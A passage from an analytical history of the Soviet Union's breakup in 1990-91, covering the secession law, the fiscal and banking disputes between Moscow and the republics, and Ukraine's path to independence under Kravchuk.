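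1. The republic's parliament, or a tenth of its voters by petition, called a referendum.
2. Two thirds of all eligible voters had to choose to leave. Autonomous republics voted separately and could stay in the Soviet Union, and officials would count the votes separately in areas where other ethnic groups were concentrated.
3. A transition of up to five years followed, in which the republic and the centre settled questions of property, debt and territory.
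4. In the last year, a tenth of the voters could demand a second referendum, which again needed a two-thirds majority.
5. The Soviet Congress of People's Deputies confirmed that the process was complete.

A republic that lost its referendum had to wait ten years for another.

Critics called the secession law a law on how not to secede. It required the support of two-thirds of all eligible voters, so if 80 percent took part, more than 83 percent of them had to vote for leaving. In Latvia, where Latvians were only a little over half of the population, this was probably impossible without the votes of many Russian speakers. Georgia could have met the threshold and still lost its autonomous republics.

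The Baltic republics, which said they had never legally joined the union, saw no reason to follow a procedure for leaving it. In 1990 most other republics wanted to control their own economies within the union, not leave it, so a secession law did not help them. Armenia came closest to using the procedure when it called its September 1991 referendum more than six months in advance. But the coup had failed by the time Armenians voted, and their parliament declared independence within days of the vote instead of beginning a transition.

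The law also gave Moscow no new means of enforcement. Moscow could put pressure on a republic that ignored the procedure, as it did when it blockaded Lithuania, but it could have done that without the law.

### How the centre collected its money

The Soviet tax system worked well only while everyone obeyed Moscow. The state owned the factories and set their prices, so most taxes were transfers from one state account to another. Personal income tax, with a top rate of 13 percent on wages, was a minor source of revenue, much smaller than two others Keller describes.

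The turnover tax was the gap between the wholesale and retail prices of a product, minus an allowance for the costs of trade. If a factory sold a coat for 60 roubles, the shop charged 100 and the allowance was 5, the state took 35. Officials set the gap separately for each product, so there was no general rate. The profit tax was a share of a factory's profit, and the factory and its ministry negotiated the amount.

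The profit tax went to whichever level of government ran the factory, so moving a factory from a Soviet ministry to a republic also moved its tax. For the turnover tax, Moscow decided how much each republic could spend, estimated its other income and let it keep enough of the tax to fill the gap, so the percentage it kept varied by republic and from year to year. Republics and local governments paid for most schooling, health care and social security, while Moscow paid for defence, internal security and most investment. Only Moscow could run a deficit or borrow from the state bank.

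Keller gives the share of the turnover tax that each republic kept from the amount raised on its territory. These are some of his figures, in percent:

| Republic | 1980 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All republics | 58 | 75 | 82 |
| Russia | 48 | 71 | 84 |
| Ukraine | 55 | 61 | 68 |
| Belarus | 64 | 86 | 71 |
| Estonia | 57 | 84 | 76 |
| Latvia | 43 | 58 | 57 |
| Lithuania | 91 | 78 | 94 |
| Uzbekistan | 98 | 100 | 100 |
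| Kazakhstan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These shares are a poor measure of the republics' defiance. Russia's share rose from 48 to 84 percent in ten years, but almost two thirds of the rise came by 1989, before Yeltsin led the Russian parliament. Estonia's share fell in 1990, when Estonia was one of the most rebellious republics. Kazakhstan kept everything because its planned spending was high compared with its other income. The high percentages show that the republics already held much of the money, but until 1990 Moscow set the percentages, and the republics wanted that power for themselves.

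The centre had also weakened its own finances. A 1987 law gave factory managers more control over investment and reduced what factories owed the state. Payments from enterprise profits fell from 34.3 percent of Soviet budget revenue in 1987 to 27.1 percent in 1990. The republics' share of the profit tax rose from 35 percent in 1987 to 54 percent in 1989, as the centre began to put more factories under their control.

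A 1990 law gave the republics fully separate budgets from 1991 and allowed them to run their own deficits. Keller thinks this immediately sharpened the quarrel over revenue. A republic that was short of money could withhold what it owed Moscow, as Estonia had already done to cover a gap in its 1990 budget.

In the autumn of 1990 Gorbachev rejected a reform programme known as the 500 Days, partly because it gave only the republics the power to tax and left the central government dependent on fixed contributions from them. A plan drawn up a year later, after the coup, contained much the same arrangement. By then, Keller doubted that even such a loose federation was possible.

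### Two central banks in one city

The banks were an early target because all payments went through them. The Soviet state bank, Gosbank, had a division in every republic, and five specialised state banks dealt with industry, agriculture, housing, foreign trade and savings.

In *The Fight for Economic Reform in Russia, 1990–1991*, Malkhozova (2022) uses archives and memoirs to reconstruct how Russia took its part of the Soviet banking system. In the summer of 1990, the head of the state bank's office in Sverdlovsk telephoned Valerii Skripchenko, a Russian deputy who had worked in banking there. He warned that Soviet officials had begun to privatise the specialised banks and that the main ones would soon be gone. Skripchenko took the warning to Yeltsin, who ordered a resolution.

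*Path-Dependent Independence* (Johnson 1997), a study of Russia's central bank, describes the moves that followed. On 10 July the Soviet government announced that it would turn two of the specialised banks into joint-stock companies, with the Soviet finance ministry holding a controlling stake. On 13 July the Russian parliament declared the state banks on Russian territory to be Russia's property. Gosbank then telegraphed every bank in the country, telling them to ignore republic laws that conflicted with union laws. Branch managers in Russia now had an order from their employer that contradicted a resolution of their republic's parliament.

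On 29 July Gorbachev published a decree that only "recommended" that the republics refrain from passing laws that would break up the banking system. According to Malkhozova, finance minister Valentin Pavlov and the head of Gosbank, Viktor Gerashchenko, drafted a much stronger decree that would have annulled the Russian resolution, but Gorbachev refused to sign it because he hoped to improve relations with Yeltsin's government. This account comes largely from Pavlov, who took part in the coup against Gorbachev a year later and blamed him for the country's collapse. But it is consistent with the mild wording of the July decree, and Gorbachev and Yeltsin did agree to cooperate on economic reform at the end of that month.

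Russia still had to take control of a bank. In August its parliament appointed Georgii Matiukhin, a former intelligence officer with a doctorate on credit money, to run one. The staff at Gosbank's Russian office would not let him into the building. Gerashchenko said that the appointment did not bind him and that the Russians could build a bank from nothing, as the Estonians had done. Matiukhin returned with a group of deputies, in what he later called a "storm", and they told the staff that Russia's central bank would be built from their office. By his account, the staff liked the idea.

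According to Johnson, Matiukhin then used coercion, persuasion and bribery to win over branches in the rest of Russia. Seven other republics passed similar measures between July and October 1990. That December, Russia adopted its central banking law nine days before the Soviet parliament adopted one. Malkhozova notes that some of the people drafting the Soviet law had moved to the Russian bank, which slowed work on the Soviet law and sped up work on the Russian one.

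Gosbank and the Russian central bank operated side by side until the end of 1991, and the Russian bank offered commercial banks easier terms. *Russian Federation* (Wolf, Berengaut and colleagues, 1992), a review by International Monetary Fund staff, reports that it lent to them for industrial credit at 6 to 9 percent, while Gosbank charged 12. It usually required them to hold 2 percent of deposits in reserve, while Gosbank required 12 to 15 percent. These terms attracted banks to the Russian system, but also helped them lend far more. Credit in Russia grew by 140 percent in the first eleven months of 1991, compared with 97 percent in the whole Soviet Union over the full year. All the republics still used the same rouble, so the resulting inflation spread beyond Russia.

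### Russia's contribution for 1991

In late December 1990 the Soviet government asked Russia for 132 billion roubles for the 1991 union budget. According to Malkhozova, the Russian parliament allocated 23.4 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Economy in Peril as Russia Slashes Funding* put the cut at 85 percent, apparently using a slightly higher starting figure. Russia had financed more than half of the union's spending in 1990, so the Soviet government would begin 1991 without a workable budget.

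Gorbachev told the Soviet Congress that the money for soldiers, civil servants and pensions would soon run out, and that Russia's course would break up the country. Mikhail Bocharov, who chaired Russia's economic council, answered that Russia should know where its money went, and asked about the 14 billion roubles for science. The dispute also divided Yeltsin's side. Boris Fedorov, Russia's finance minister, resigned because he thought the cut in Russia's payments to the Soviet budget was separatist and would harm the whole economy.

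Georgii Shakhnazarov, an adviser to Gorbachev, thought Russia was trying to dominate the central government or even replace it. "He who pays the piper calls the tune," he said.

In early January the two sides reached a compromise. According to Keller, Yeltsin said on 5 January that Russia had agreed to pay about 78 billion roubles, 27 billion less than the centre wanted, so the centre had already lowered its claim from 132 billion to about 105 billion. Russia would pay more than three times what its parliament had voted, but its share of the union budget would fall from over half to under a third, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev, Foe Resolve Budget Dispute* reported.

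Russia did not keep to the agreement. In late March the Soviet finance minister, Vladimir Orlov, said that Russia had failed to transfer 66 billion roubles. That seems too high for three months, since a quarter of the agreed sum would have been less than 20 billion. Orlov may have been counting money due later in the year. He said that Ukraine, Georgia, Moldova, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were not paying either. On 4 April the Soviet parliament appealed to all fifteen republics to make their full contributions. On 10 April a senior member of its planning and finance committee said that Russia had withheld all of the tax on profits since 1 January, along with a new 5 percent sales tax.

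According to Keller, even before the August coup of 1991, the republics passed on less than 40 percent of the tax revenue that the law assigned to the centre. The centre hardly cut its spending in response, and in the first quarter it spent more than two and a half times what the republics had transferred.

Latvia's finance minister, Elmārs Siliņš, described Moscow's demands in a March interview with the Riga newspaper *Sovetskaya Molodezh*, translated in *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1991), a US government publication from JPRS. Moscow wanted a billion roubles for a new stabilisation fund, almost half a billion in other payments and 550 million for union programmes. Latvia offered 350 million for the programmes, payable at once. Moscow also claimed the 1.7 billion roubles that Latvia would supposedly save on subsidies once retail prices rose, but Siliņš said Latvia was already paying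 this money to its people as compensation. A month later, Latvia's prime minister announced that Moscow had settled for 350 million, about 8 percent of the 4.2 billion it had demanded in total.

Even a republic that was not defying Moscow could take over tax collection. Uzbekistan's tax law of 15 February 1991, printed in the same JPRS collection, applied the union's rates of 45 percent on ordinary profits and 80 and 90 percent on excess profits, but all of the money went first into the Uzbek budget. The Uzbek and Soviet parliaments would then agree on how to divide it.

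### Bidding for factories

Russia also tried to win over the factories. On 22 January 1991 its government issued rules for moving an enterprise from Soviet to Russian control and offered a lower profit tax to those that moved. The table applies the Soviet and Russian rates, which Keller gives, to 100 roubles of ordinary profit. The last row uses a further Russian cut that Wolf and colleagues report.

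| Arrangement | Factory keeps | Republic gets | Centre gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union law, January 1991: tax of 45 | 55 | up to 23 | 22 |
| Russian control: tax of 38, nothing passed on | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Russian control: tax of 38, centre paid its 22 | 62 | 16 | 22 |
| Gorbachev's decree, 23 March 1991: tax of 35 | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Russian control, April 1991: tax of 32, nothing passed on | 68 | 32 | 0 |

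A factory that moved to Russian control in January gained 7 roubles. If Russia kept the whole tax, it gained 15 and the centre lost 22. If Russia had kept paying the centre its 22 roubles, it would have had 16 left and lost 7 on every factory it attracted. The lower rate therefore brought Russia more money only because it was withholding the centre's share.

Gorbachev responded in March with a decree that would leave factories 3 roubles more of every 100 in profit than Russia's offer did. The centre gave up 5 roubles per 100 from factories that had stayed loyal. It also cut the republics' share from 23 to 18, which hurt republics that had followed union law and never tried to undercut Moscow. The Soviet parliament had not yet approved the decree when Russia cut its own rate to 32 percent in April. A director who had waited since January now kept 68 roubles per 100 instead of 55, which left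 the governments 32 to argue over instead of 45.

Moscow and the republics were competing for the same tax base in the same place, and Keller calls the result self-destructive. Economists often think that competition between local governments is healthy because people and firms can move to the place whose taxes and services suit them best. Keller explains that in this case few people moved in response to tax laws, which changed too quickly to plan around, and that a factory could change jurisdiction without moving.

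Besides the lower tax, Wolf and colleagues report that factories under Russian control could pay higher wages and cover the cost with government subsidies. By March 1991, the factories that had decided to switch to Russian control included a Leningrad maker of lifting equipment, a chemical works in Novgorod and the Yantar shipyard in Kaliningrad.

In the coalfields the pressure came from miners, who were on strike in several regions that spring, including at 12 of the 13 mines in Vorkuta, in the Arctic. According to Soviet news agency reports reprinted by JPRS, they doubted that the Soviet government could solve their social problems or rescue the industry, and they wanted their mines transferred to Russia. Ivan Silaev, Russia's prime minister, told them the transfer would be "not the change of a signboard", because the issue was who owned the mines and could sell the coal. At Raspadskaya,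 a major mine in the Kuzbass region of Siberia, miners ended their political strike after Russia took over.

The new owners also took over the enterprises' losses. Russia's finance ministry estimated that the transfers did almost nothing for Russia's budget, because the extra subsidies used up the extra tax revenue. The ministry was an interested party, but its estimate is plausible for an industry like coal.

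In early June 1991 Ukraine's prime minister, Vitold Fokin, told the Ukrainian parliament that the republic must take control of all Soviet enterprises on its territory. He complained that Soviet ministries were turning factories into joint-stock companies just to stop Ukraine from taking them over. Some officials were also turning state banks and enterprises into companies of their own. But about a week later, Fokin said in an interview that his government had no intention of owning the Soviet enterprises. It had already had a bad experience with the coal industry and could not afford the rest.

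Fokin may have meant that Ukraine wanted authority over the factories without responsibility for their losses. Either way, his change of mind makes it hard to explain the takeovers as only an attempt to raise revenue. A government that wanted only money would have taken the profitable factories and left the mines to Moscow. Control also let a republic's leaders settle strikes and decide where coal and other products went when shops were empty.

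### Why nobody wanted to pay

Keller explains the withholding as a free-rider problem. He treats a stable budget as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help pay for it. If the union kept its deficit small, prices would rise more slowly in every republic, including those that had paid nothing.

Latvia's settlement shows why republics were tempted not to pay into the Soviet budget. Latvia avoided paying about 3.9 billion roubles, a large sum for a small economy but only 1.4 percent of the 280 billion rouble deficit that Keller forecast for the whole Soviet budget in 1991. Latvians would have had nearly the same inflation if their government had paid in full. Every small republic could make the same calculation, whatever it expected the others to do. This was a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone paid, but each did better by not paying.

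A central government normally solves this problem by forcing everyone to pay. The Soviet centre no longer could, and it was acting much like the republics. It set up the stabilisation funds jointly with them, then covered its own share with a 5-billion-rouble loan from the central bank. The Baltic republics stopped contributing. The centre also competed with Russia for popularity. In May 1990 the Soviet parliament passed a pension law that the country could not afford, and a few months later Russia passed a more generous one that would cost another 15 billion roubles. New social programmes had cost about 3 billion roubles a year in the late 1980s, but governments planned to spend more than 90 billion on them in 1991.

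The free-rider theory fits Russia less well than Latvia. A free rider counts on others to keep the service going, and Russia was too big to count on the other republics. It had provided more than half of the union budget, so a huge deficit was certain once it stopped paying, and Russians would suffer from the resulting inflation as much as anyone. Shakhnazarov's explanation seems better. In his account, Yeltsin's government wanted to decide what the union spent, and withholding money was its strongest means of doing so.

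Lithuania is a different kind of exception. The Soviet army was one of the main things the union budget paid for, and after January 1991 Lithuanians could hardly regard it as a free benefit. Keller himself accepts that some republics were using their budgets to pursue independence.

Even though the republics kept the money, one estimate that Keller cites attributes about 62 percent of the 1991 deficit to them, including 37 percent to Russia alone. Withholding was only one cause of the crisis. Price subsidies made up a fifth of all budget spending in 1989, before the republics began to withhold on a large scale, and the enterprise law of 1987 had already reduced what factories paid. Keller argues that the half-finished state of the system did the most damage, because the centre could no longer enforce the old rules and nobody had agreed on new ones.

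### The centre runs out of money

After the August coup the republics' payments fell almost to nothing, and on 1 November Russia stopped paying altogether. In mid-November Yeltsin issued decrees taking over Soviet finances. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Takes Control Over Soviet Finances*, Russia's central bank would set the value of the rouble from 1 January, so Russia would in effect dictate to the other republics. On 22 November the Russian parliament voted to take over Gosbank, including its currency presses.

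Six days later Gerashchenko announced that Gosbank had 3 billion roubles left, according to Interfax's *USSR State Bank only has enough money for a day or two* (1991). He said he would have to stop all payments from the union budget on Monday, including those for the army and the parliament itself, unless the Soviet parliament approved a loan of 90.5 billion roubles to the finance ministry. One chamber voted for the loan. Russian deputies proposed delaying discussion of an emergency budget by another week.

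By then Russia had agreed to take over most of the Soviet finance ministry's spending, which added 43.5 billion roubles to its budget in November and December. Less than a year after cutting its contribution, Yeltsin's government was paying most of the union's bills and could choose which ones to pay.

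## Ukraine, 1990 to 1991: Kravchuk and the end of the union treaty

On 16 July 1990, five weeks after Russia's parliament did the same, Ukraine's parliament declared sovereignty by 355 votes to 4. Ukraine had about 52 million people, more than any republic except Russia. For the next year its leaders neither left the Soviet Union nor accepted the union treaty, the new agreement with which Gorbachev hoped to hold the republics together. Leonid Kravchuk, until recently the Ukrainian Communist Party's chief propagandist, was the politician most responsible for this delay.

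### Kravchuk and Rukh

Ukraine was slow to change under Gorbachev. Volodymyr Shcherbytskyi, who had replaced Petro Shelest as first secretary in 1972, kept his post until September 1989 and ran the republic much as he had under Brezhnev. That month, about a year after the Baltic popular fronts appeared, Ukrainian writers and former dissidents held the founding congress of Rukh ("Movement"). Like the Baltic fronts, it declared its support for Gorbachev's reforms, and its full name was the Popular Movement of Ukraine for Perestroika.

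Kravchuk oversaw ideology for the Ukrainian party and led its media campaign against Rukh. He also attended Rukh's founding congress and assured the delegates that Rukh could take part in the next elections. According to Kuzio's *Ukraine* (2000), a political history of these years, the authorities then delayed Rukh's registration until February 1990, after the deadline for nominating candidates.

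Rukh claimed 633,000 members by October 1990, but they were unevenly spread. Nearly half the delegates at its second congress came from western Ukraine, and 95 percent were ethnic Ukrainians. More than a fifth of the republic's people were Russian, and many Ukrainians in the east and south spoke Russian. Rukh was strongest in Galicia, the three regions around Lviv that had belonged to Poland until 1939. Galicia had only about a tenth of the republic's population.

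### The parliament of March 1990

Rukh could not nominate candidates, so it fought the March 1990 elections through an alliance called the Democratic Bloc. The Bloc won roughly a quarter of the 450 seats. It took 43 of 47 seats in Galicia and 16 of 22 in Kyiv, but in the south only 2 of its 16 candidates won. Communist Party members took 373 seats, though some were reformers who sided with the Bloc.

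By June the deputies had divided into two main camps. About 125 joined the opposition People's Council. The party loyalists formed a larger group under Oleksandr Moroz, which became known as the Group of 239, named for the size of its vote. Its official name was "For the Soviet Sovereignty of Ukraine", so even the loyalists had accepted the word "sovereignty". Many of the other deputies were uncommitted, including 24 of the 67 who came from industrial management.

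The opposition had influence beyond its share of seats. Its deputies attended regularly, while many Communists were busy with party or government jobs and were used to a parliament that decided nothing. The majority also let opposition deputies chair several committees, including those on foreign affairs, human rights and economic reform. These posts came with seats on the Presidium, which could issue decrees between sessions. Kuzio thinks the Communists underestimated how much parliament now mattered.

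The majority then lost its leader. Volodymyr Ivashko, Shcherbytskyi's successor, had become chairman of parliament on 4 June, but on 11 July he left for Moscow to become Gorbachev's deputy in the Soviet Communist Party. Wilson (1993), in *Modern Ukrainian Nationalism*, treats this as a turning point because it showed Ukrainians that their leaders' ambitions lay in Moscow and separated the posts of party first secretary and parliamentary chairman, which Ivashko had until recently held together. Stanislav Hurenko, an orthodox Communist, was now first secretary, and parliament needed a new chairman.

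### 355 votes to 4

While parliament debated the declaration of sovereignty, 63 Communist deputies were in Moscow at the party congress that Yeltsin walked out of. Their absence weakened the majority's control of the debate but cannot explain the result. The opposition had only about 125 votes, so at least 230 of the 355 votes in favor must have come from other deputies, most of them Communists.

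These deputies had several reasons to vote yes. Under pressure from the Democratic Bloc, their party had already promised sovereignty within a "renewed Soviet federation" in its programme for the March elections, and its Central Committee had repeated the promise in April. Russia's declaration in June had made the idea respectable. Ukrainians had also reacted with unexpected hostility to the price reforms the Soviet government announced in May, which made it unwise to look like Moscow's representative.

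The deputies assembled the text from five competing drafts. The English version on the parliament's website, the Verkhovna Rada's *Declaration of State Sovereignty of Ukraine*, shows how much the Communists accepted:

- Ukraine's constitution and laws were supreme on its territory.
- The land, natural resources and economic capacity of the republic belonged to its people, who were also entitled to a share of the union's gold, precious stones and hard currency.
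- Ukraine could set up its own banks and taxes and, if necessary, its own currency.
- It had the right to its own armed forces, and its conscripts would "as a rule" serve at home.
- It intended to become a neutral state without nuclear weapons.
- It could claim compensation for environmental damage caused by union authorities. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster had taken place there four years earlier.

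The opposition had to make concessions in other passages. The declaration gave Ukraine the right to an army without creating one, and it let Ukrainians keep Soviet citizenship alongside their own, which many in the People's Council had opposed. It ended with a statement that its principles would be used in preparing a new union agreement.

That sentence let both sides vote for the same text. According to OSA Archivum's *Declaration of State Sovereignty of Ukraine*, the Communists wanted a basis for negotiating the union treaty, and the opposition wanted a step towards independence. Serhii Koniev, a deputy leader of Rukh, called the vote "the beginning of independence". Ivan Pliushch, the parliament's deputy chairman, celebrated it as sovereignty within a renewed Soviet federation.

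The Communists also thought the declaration carried little risk. Most regarded it as a statement of intent, and almost all of it contradicted Ukraine's constitution at the time. But it gave the opposition a text to quote whenever the leadership hesitated. In October the deputies amended the constitution to put Ukrainian law above union law.

On 23 July, a week after the declaration, parliament elected Kravchuk chairman. *The Formation of the Ukrainian State, 1990-1994* (Beniuk 2002) gives the date as 24 July. The People's Council boycotted the vote and said it took no responsibility for what he might do. Kuzio believes the party chose Kravchuk and Hurenko as a pair to lead a counter-attack against the opposition.

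### The student hunger strike

The party launched its counter-attack later than planned. On 30 September, the day the autumn session opened, between 100,000 and 200,000 people demonstrated in Kyiv against the union treaty. Two days later, up to 150 students from Kyiv and Lviv began a hunger strike beside Lenin's statue on the city's main square. They demanded new elections, the resignation of the prime minister, Vitalii Masol, and a state takeover of the Communist Party's property. They also demanded that conscripts serve only in Ukraine and that Ukraine sign no union treaty.

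The authorities hesitated to clear the square, as the police would have done in earlier years, and the crowds supporting the students grew. On 17 October parliament accepted most of the demands, and within a week Vitold Fokin had replaced Masol. The students had even surprised most of the People's Council, which was not organised enough to press for more.

The most important part of the agreement for the union concerned the treaty. The Presidium had already said that Ukraine would sign nothing until it had revised its constitution, and the students wanted to hold the Presidium to that. A new constitution would take about a year, which gave Kravchuk a respectable reason to put off Gorbachev. He soon became head of the 59-member commission drafting the constitution and could influence how long the work took.

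The conservatives recovered in November. The majority restricted demonstrations on working days and cut the quorum from two thirds of the deputies to half, so that the opposition could no longer stop business by walking out. It also stripped Stepan Khmara, the most outspoken radical in parliament, of his immunity, and police arrested him in the building on an assault charge that Kuzio describes as a set-up.

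A declassified American assessment from this period, *Growing Radicalization in the Ukraine*, described Kravchuk and Fokin as trying to partly satisfy Rukh while keeping power and giving Moscow no reason to intervene. It predicted that Ukraine would reject Gorbachev's first draft of the treaty, published that November, because the draft kept a strong central government. It also said Ukraine might drift into independence in practice without ever reaching an agreement with Moscow.

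### Two questions on one day

The Soviet army's attack in Vilnius in January 1991 exposed the division among Ukraine's leaders. The Presidium, under Kravchuk, condemned the use of force in any republic without the consent of its legitimate authorities, while the party's Central Committee, under Hurenko, condemned the Lithuanian "separatists". Hurenko said that Kravchuk's speech to a party meeting in February had shocked many of those present. Kravchuk complained that many Communist deputies still behaved as if parliament were a party meeting.

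That spring Gorbachev called a referendum to strengthen his position in the treaty talks. He asked voters whether they wanted to preserve the Soviet Union as "a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics". The loyalists in Kyiv wanted no other question on the ballot, but they won only 135 votes. On 27 February Kravchuk won a vote of 277 to 32 to add a Ukrainian question, which asked whether Ukraine should belong to a union of sovereign states on the basis of its declaration of sovereignty. The opposition-run councils of Galicia added a third question, on independence.

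About 83 percent of those eligible voted on 17 March. The table gives some of the results that Kuzio reports, as percentages voting yes.

| Region | Gorbachev's union | Union based on Ukraine's declaration | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lviv (Galicia) | 16.4 | 30.1 | 90 |
| Kyiv city | 44.6 | 77.8 | Not asked |
| Kharkiv (east) | 75.8 | 83.8 | Not asked |
| Donetsk (east) | 84.8 | 88.2 | Not asked |
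| Crimea | 87.6 | 84.7 | Not asked |
| All Ukraine | 70.5 | 80.2 | 88.4 (Galicia only) |

The two national majorities overlap, so at least half of the voters must have said yes to both questions. A voter who wanted Ukraine to have more power within the union could reasonably approve both, so these voters were not necessarily confused. But the declaration put Ukrainian law above union law, and Gorbachev's federation would have needed union law to prevail in at least some matters, so no treaty could fully satisfy both answers.

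Kravchuk ignored the results of Gorbachev's question and the Galician one. He cited the result of the Ukrainian question, together with the agreement with the students, as his authority to negotiate only for a commonwealth of sovereign states, and held that Ukraine would first have to build up its own institutions. Eighty percent of voters had endorsed his position, and it committed him to very little.

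### Why the majority broke up

By June 1991 Kravchuk was saying that the Group of 239 no longer existed in practice. Wilson and Kuzio both attribute its break-up to its members' different careers. Party officials under Hurenko still looked to Moscow for promotion and instructions. Ministers, factory directors and farm chairmen depended on resources that Moscow was less and less able to supply. Wilson writes that ministries in Moscow controlled 96 percent of Ukraine's official economy as late as 1990, so the managers stood to gain a great deal of freedom from a Ukrainian government they could influence.

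Industrial deputies such as Leonid Kuchma, the director of a huge rocket factory, therefore began to vote for measures that the opposition had long wanted. Parliament set up a national bank, claimed control of all Soviet enterprises in Ukraine and declared that only Ukraine could levy taxes there. Some of these acts had little immediate effect, and Fokin soon had doubts about taking over the enterprises. But the votes gave Kravchuk a majority that did not depend on Hurenko.

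Wilson calls these officials "national communists", meaning that they now pursued their ambitions within Ukraine and needed a Ukrainian state to do so, not that they had become sincere nationalists. In July parliament created a presidency, with an election to follow on 1 December. The People's Council supported the new office as a way to bypass the party, and Kravchuk was the obvious candidate.

### The treaty that Ukraine did not sign

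In 1989, before most republics had declared sovereignty, Gorbachev refused to negotiate a new union treaty. Kuzio argues that most republics would have settled for one then and that Gorbachev's refusal made their later demands more radical. This is plausible, though a new treaty would hardly have satisfied the Baltic republics for long.

Gorbachev resumed the talks on 23 April 1991 with the leaders of nine republics at Novo-Ogarevo, a government residence outside Moscow. Five days earlier, Kravchuk had met the leaders of Russia, Belarus, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan in Kyiv to agree on a common position for the talks.

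The final draft gave the republics much of what they had claimed in their declarations. They would own their land and natural resources and could deal directly with foreign states. Their laws would prevail on any matter they had not handed to the union, and they could suspend a union law that broke the treaty. The centre would keep defence, state security and foreign policy, with the republics sharing in some decisions. It would also keep its own taxes, at fixed rates agreed with the republics, so republics that had withheld most of the centre's revenue for months would have promised to start paying again.

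Kravchuk told Ukrainians that "our aim is not to destroy the Soviet Union", but he did not want to return to a union in which republic parliaments approved orders from Moscow. One opposition leader suspected him of saying one thing in Moscow and another in Kyiv. The Ukrainian Republican Party, founded by former political prisoners, called for a general strike if Ukraine signed the union treaty, and students threatened another hunger strike. On 27 June, 345 deputies voted to put off any discussion of the treaty until 15 September.

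Gorbachev went ahead without Ukraine, which could join later but might never do so. He planned a first signing on 20 August with Russia, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, whose leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, was one of the treaty's strongest supporters.

### The coup and the vote of 24 August

On 19 August a group of senior Soviet officials, including the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency and isolated Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They wanted to stop the union treaty from being signed. Their coup met resistance in Moscow led by Yeltsin and collapsed within three days.

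Kravchuk was more cautious than Yeltsin. General Valentin Varennikov visited him and warned that resistance would bring martial law to Ukraine. On television Kravchuk appealed for calm and said that Ukraine's constitution remained in force. The next day the Presidium voted 15 to 10, with Kravchuk in favour, that the plotters' decrees had no force in Ukraine. Rukh criticised him for not summoning the full parliament. He later said he had wanted to avoid bloodshed, and he could do little about events in Moscow in any case, but his caution had also left him able to adapt to either result.

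The failure of the coup changed the position of Communist officials in Ukraine within days. Until then Moscow had protected them from Rukh. On 23 August Yeltsin suspended the Russian Communist Party, and the next day Gorbachev resigned as head of the Soviet party and advised its Central Committee to dissolve itself. Staying loyal to the Soviet government now meant accepting one in which Yeltsin had more power than Gorbachev. The Ukrainian party's leaders had also supported the coup and could expect to answer for it. Yeltsin's decrees would not apply to them in an independent Ukraine.

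When parliament met on 24 August, thousands of people outside were demanding independence. Beniuk describes a bargain between the opposition and the Communists, in which officials would support independence in return for keeping their jobs or receiving new ones at the same pay. The deputies then declared Ukraine independent by 321 votes to 6, with 2 abstentions, subject to a referendum on 1 December.

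Ihor Yukhnovskyi, who led the People's Council, had warned during the debate that independence alone would not be enough, because Western governments admired Gorbachev and Yeltsin and might see an independent Ukraine under its old rulers as a refuge for the Soviet system. The deputies suspended the Communist Party and took over its property, and on 30 August the Presidium banned the party. Many officials who had made their careers in it sacrificed it to keep their posts.

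### December 1991

Kravchuk campaigned in the autumn for both independence and the presidency. He promised a prosperous democracy with equal rights for every nationality, a programme Beniuk calls a "social contract". Kravchuk and the local authorities also adopted much of Rukh's version of history, with its Cossack traditions and European roots. State television and newspapers carried the campaign everywhere, including to the small towns and villages that Rukh had rarely reached.

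On 1 December, 90.3 percent of voters approved independence. In Donetsk, where 85 percent had supported Gorbachev's union in March, about 84 percent voted to leave it. Even in Crimea, which had a Russian majority, about 54 percent voted for independence. Kravchuk won the presidency in the first round with about 62 percent, against about 23 percent for Viacheslav Chornovil, a former political prisoner who headed the Lviv regional council.

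Gorbachev had spent the autumn negotiating an even looser treaty, but Ukraine took no part, and Yeltsin would not join a union without Ukraine. In a union with only Belarus and the Central Asian republics, Russia would have paid most of the costs, and there would have been no other large European republic to balance the membership.

On 8 December Kravchuk, Yeltsin and the Belarusian leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, met at a government lodge in the Belovezha forest in Belarus. They agreed to annul the 1922 treaty that had founded the Soviet Union and to replace it with a loose Commonwealth of Independent States. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had all been founding members, which gave them some legal basis for acting alone. Opposition parties from ten republics had already promoted a commonwealth at a meeting in Kharkiv in January, and Kravchuk had used similar language since the March referendum.

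### Who delivered independence?

Beniuk argues that Ukraine's territorial elite, the Soviet officials and managers who ran the republic and its regions, achieved independence, and that the dissidents and Rukh were secondary. The officials wanted to protect their privileges, and they controlled the media, the economy and the polling stations. They registered the voters and counted the ballots even in Crimea, where they could have blocked a majority for independence.

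Wilson reaches a similar conclusion using party archives, the Ukrainian press and interviews with opposition leaders. He finds that the nationalists never had the support of more than about 25 to 33 percent of voters in either the March 1990 elections or the referendum a year later, when they campaigned against Gorbachev's question. Support for independence rose steadily in opinion polls only after the officials began to campaign for it in autumn 1991. Levko Lukianenko, the leader of the Republican Party and a longtime political prisoner, admitted in 1992 that victory had needed the Communists' help as well as the nationalists'.

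The December results support them. Independence won 90 percent of the vote, but Chornovil, the national movement's leading candidate, won only 23 percent. Millions of people who did not want the movement in power must have voted for its main demand after Kravchuk adopted it. Uzbekistan's Communist leaders declared independence eight days after Ukraine's without a comparable mass movement behind them, so after the coup a republic's officials evidently did not need popular pressure to leave the union.

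Before the coup, Uzbekistan was ready to sign the union treaty and Ukraine was not. Pressure from below probably accounts for much of the difference. Protests forced out Masol and secured the promise to delay the treaty, and the June postponement came after threats of a general strike and another hunger strike. In March, Ukrainian miners had gone on strike to demand that Gorbachev resign and that the declaration of sovereignty be given constitutional force. The strikes were poorly organised, but most of the miners came from the Russian-speaking east, where the party might otherwise have looked for allies against Rukh. Kuzio thinks no single demonstration was decisive, but together they persuaded officials that their future depended on adopting national demands.

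Beniuk's point about the polling stations is weaker than it looks. Local officials also ran the March 1990 elections, and the party lost Kyiv and most of Galicia despite a good deal of manipulation. Their control of the count in December shows that they did not obstruct independence, but not that they created the majority. Wilson thinks people in the east and south voted for independence mainly because they believed official promises that an independent Ukraine would be richer.

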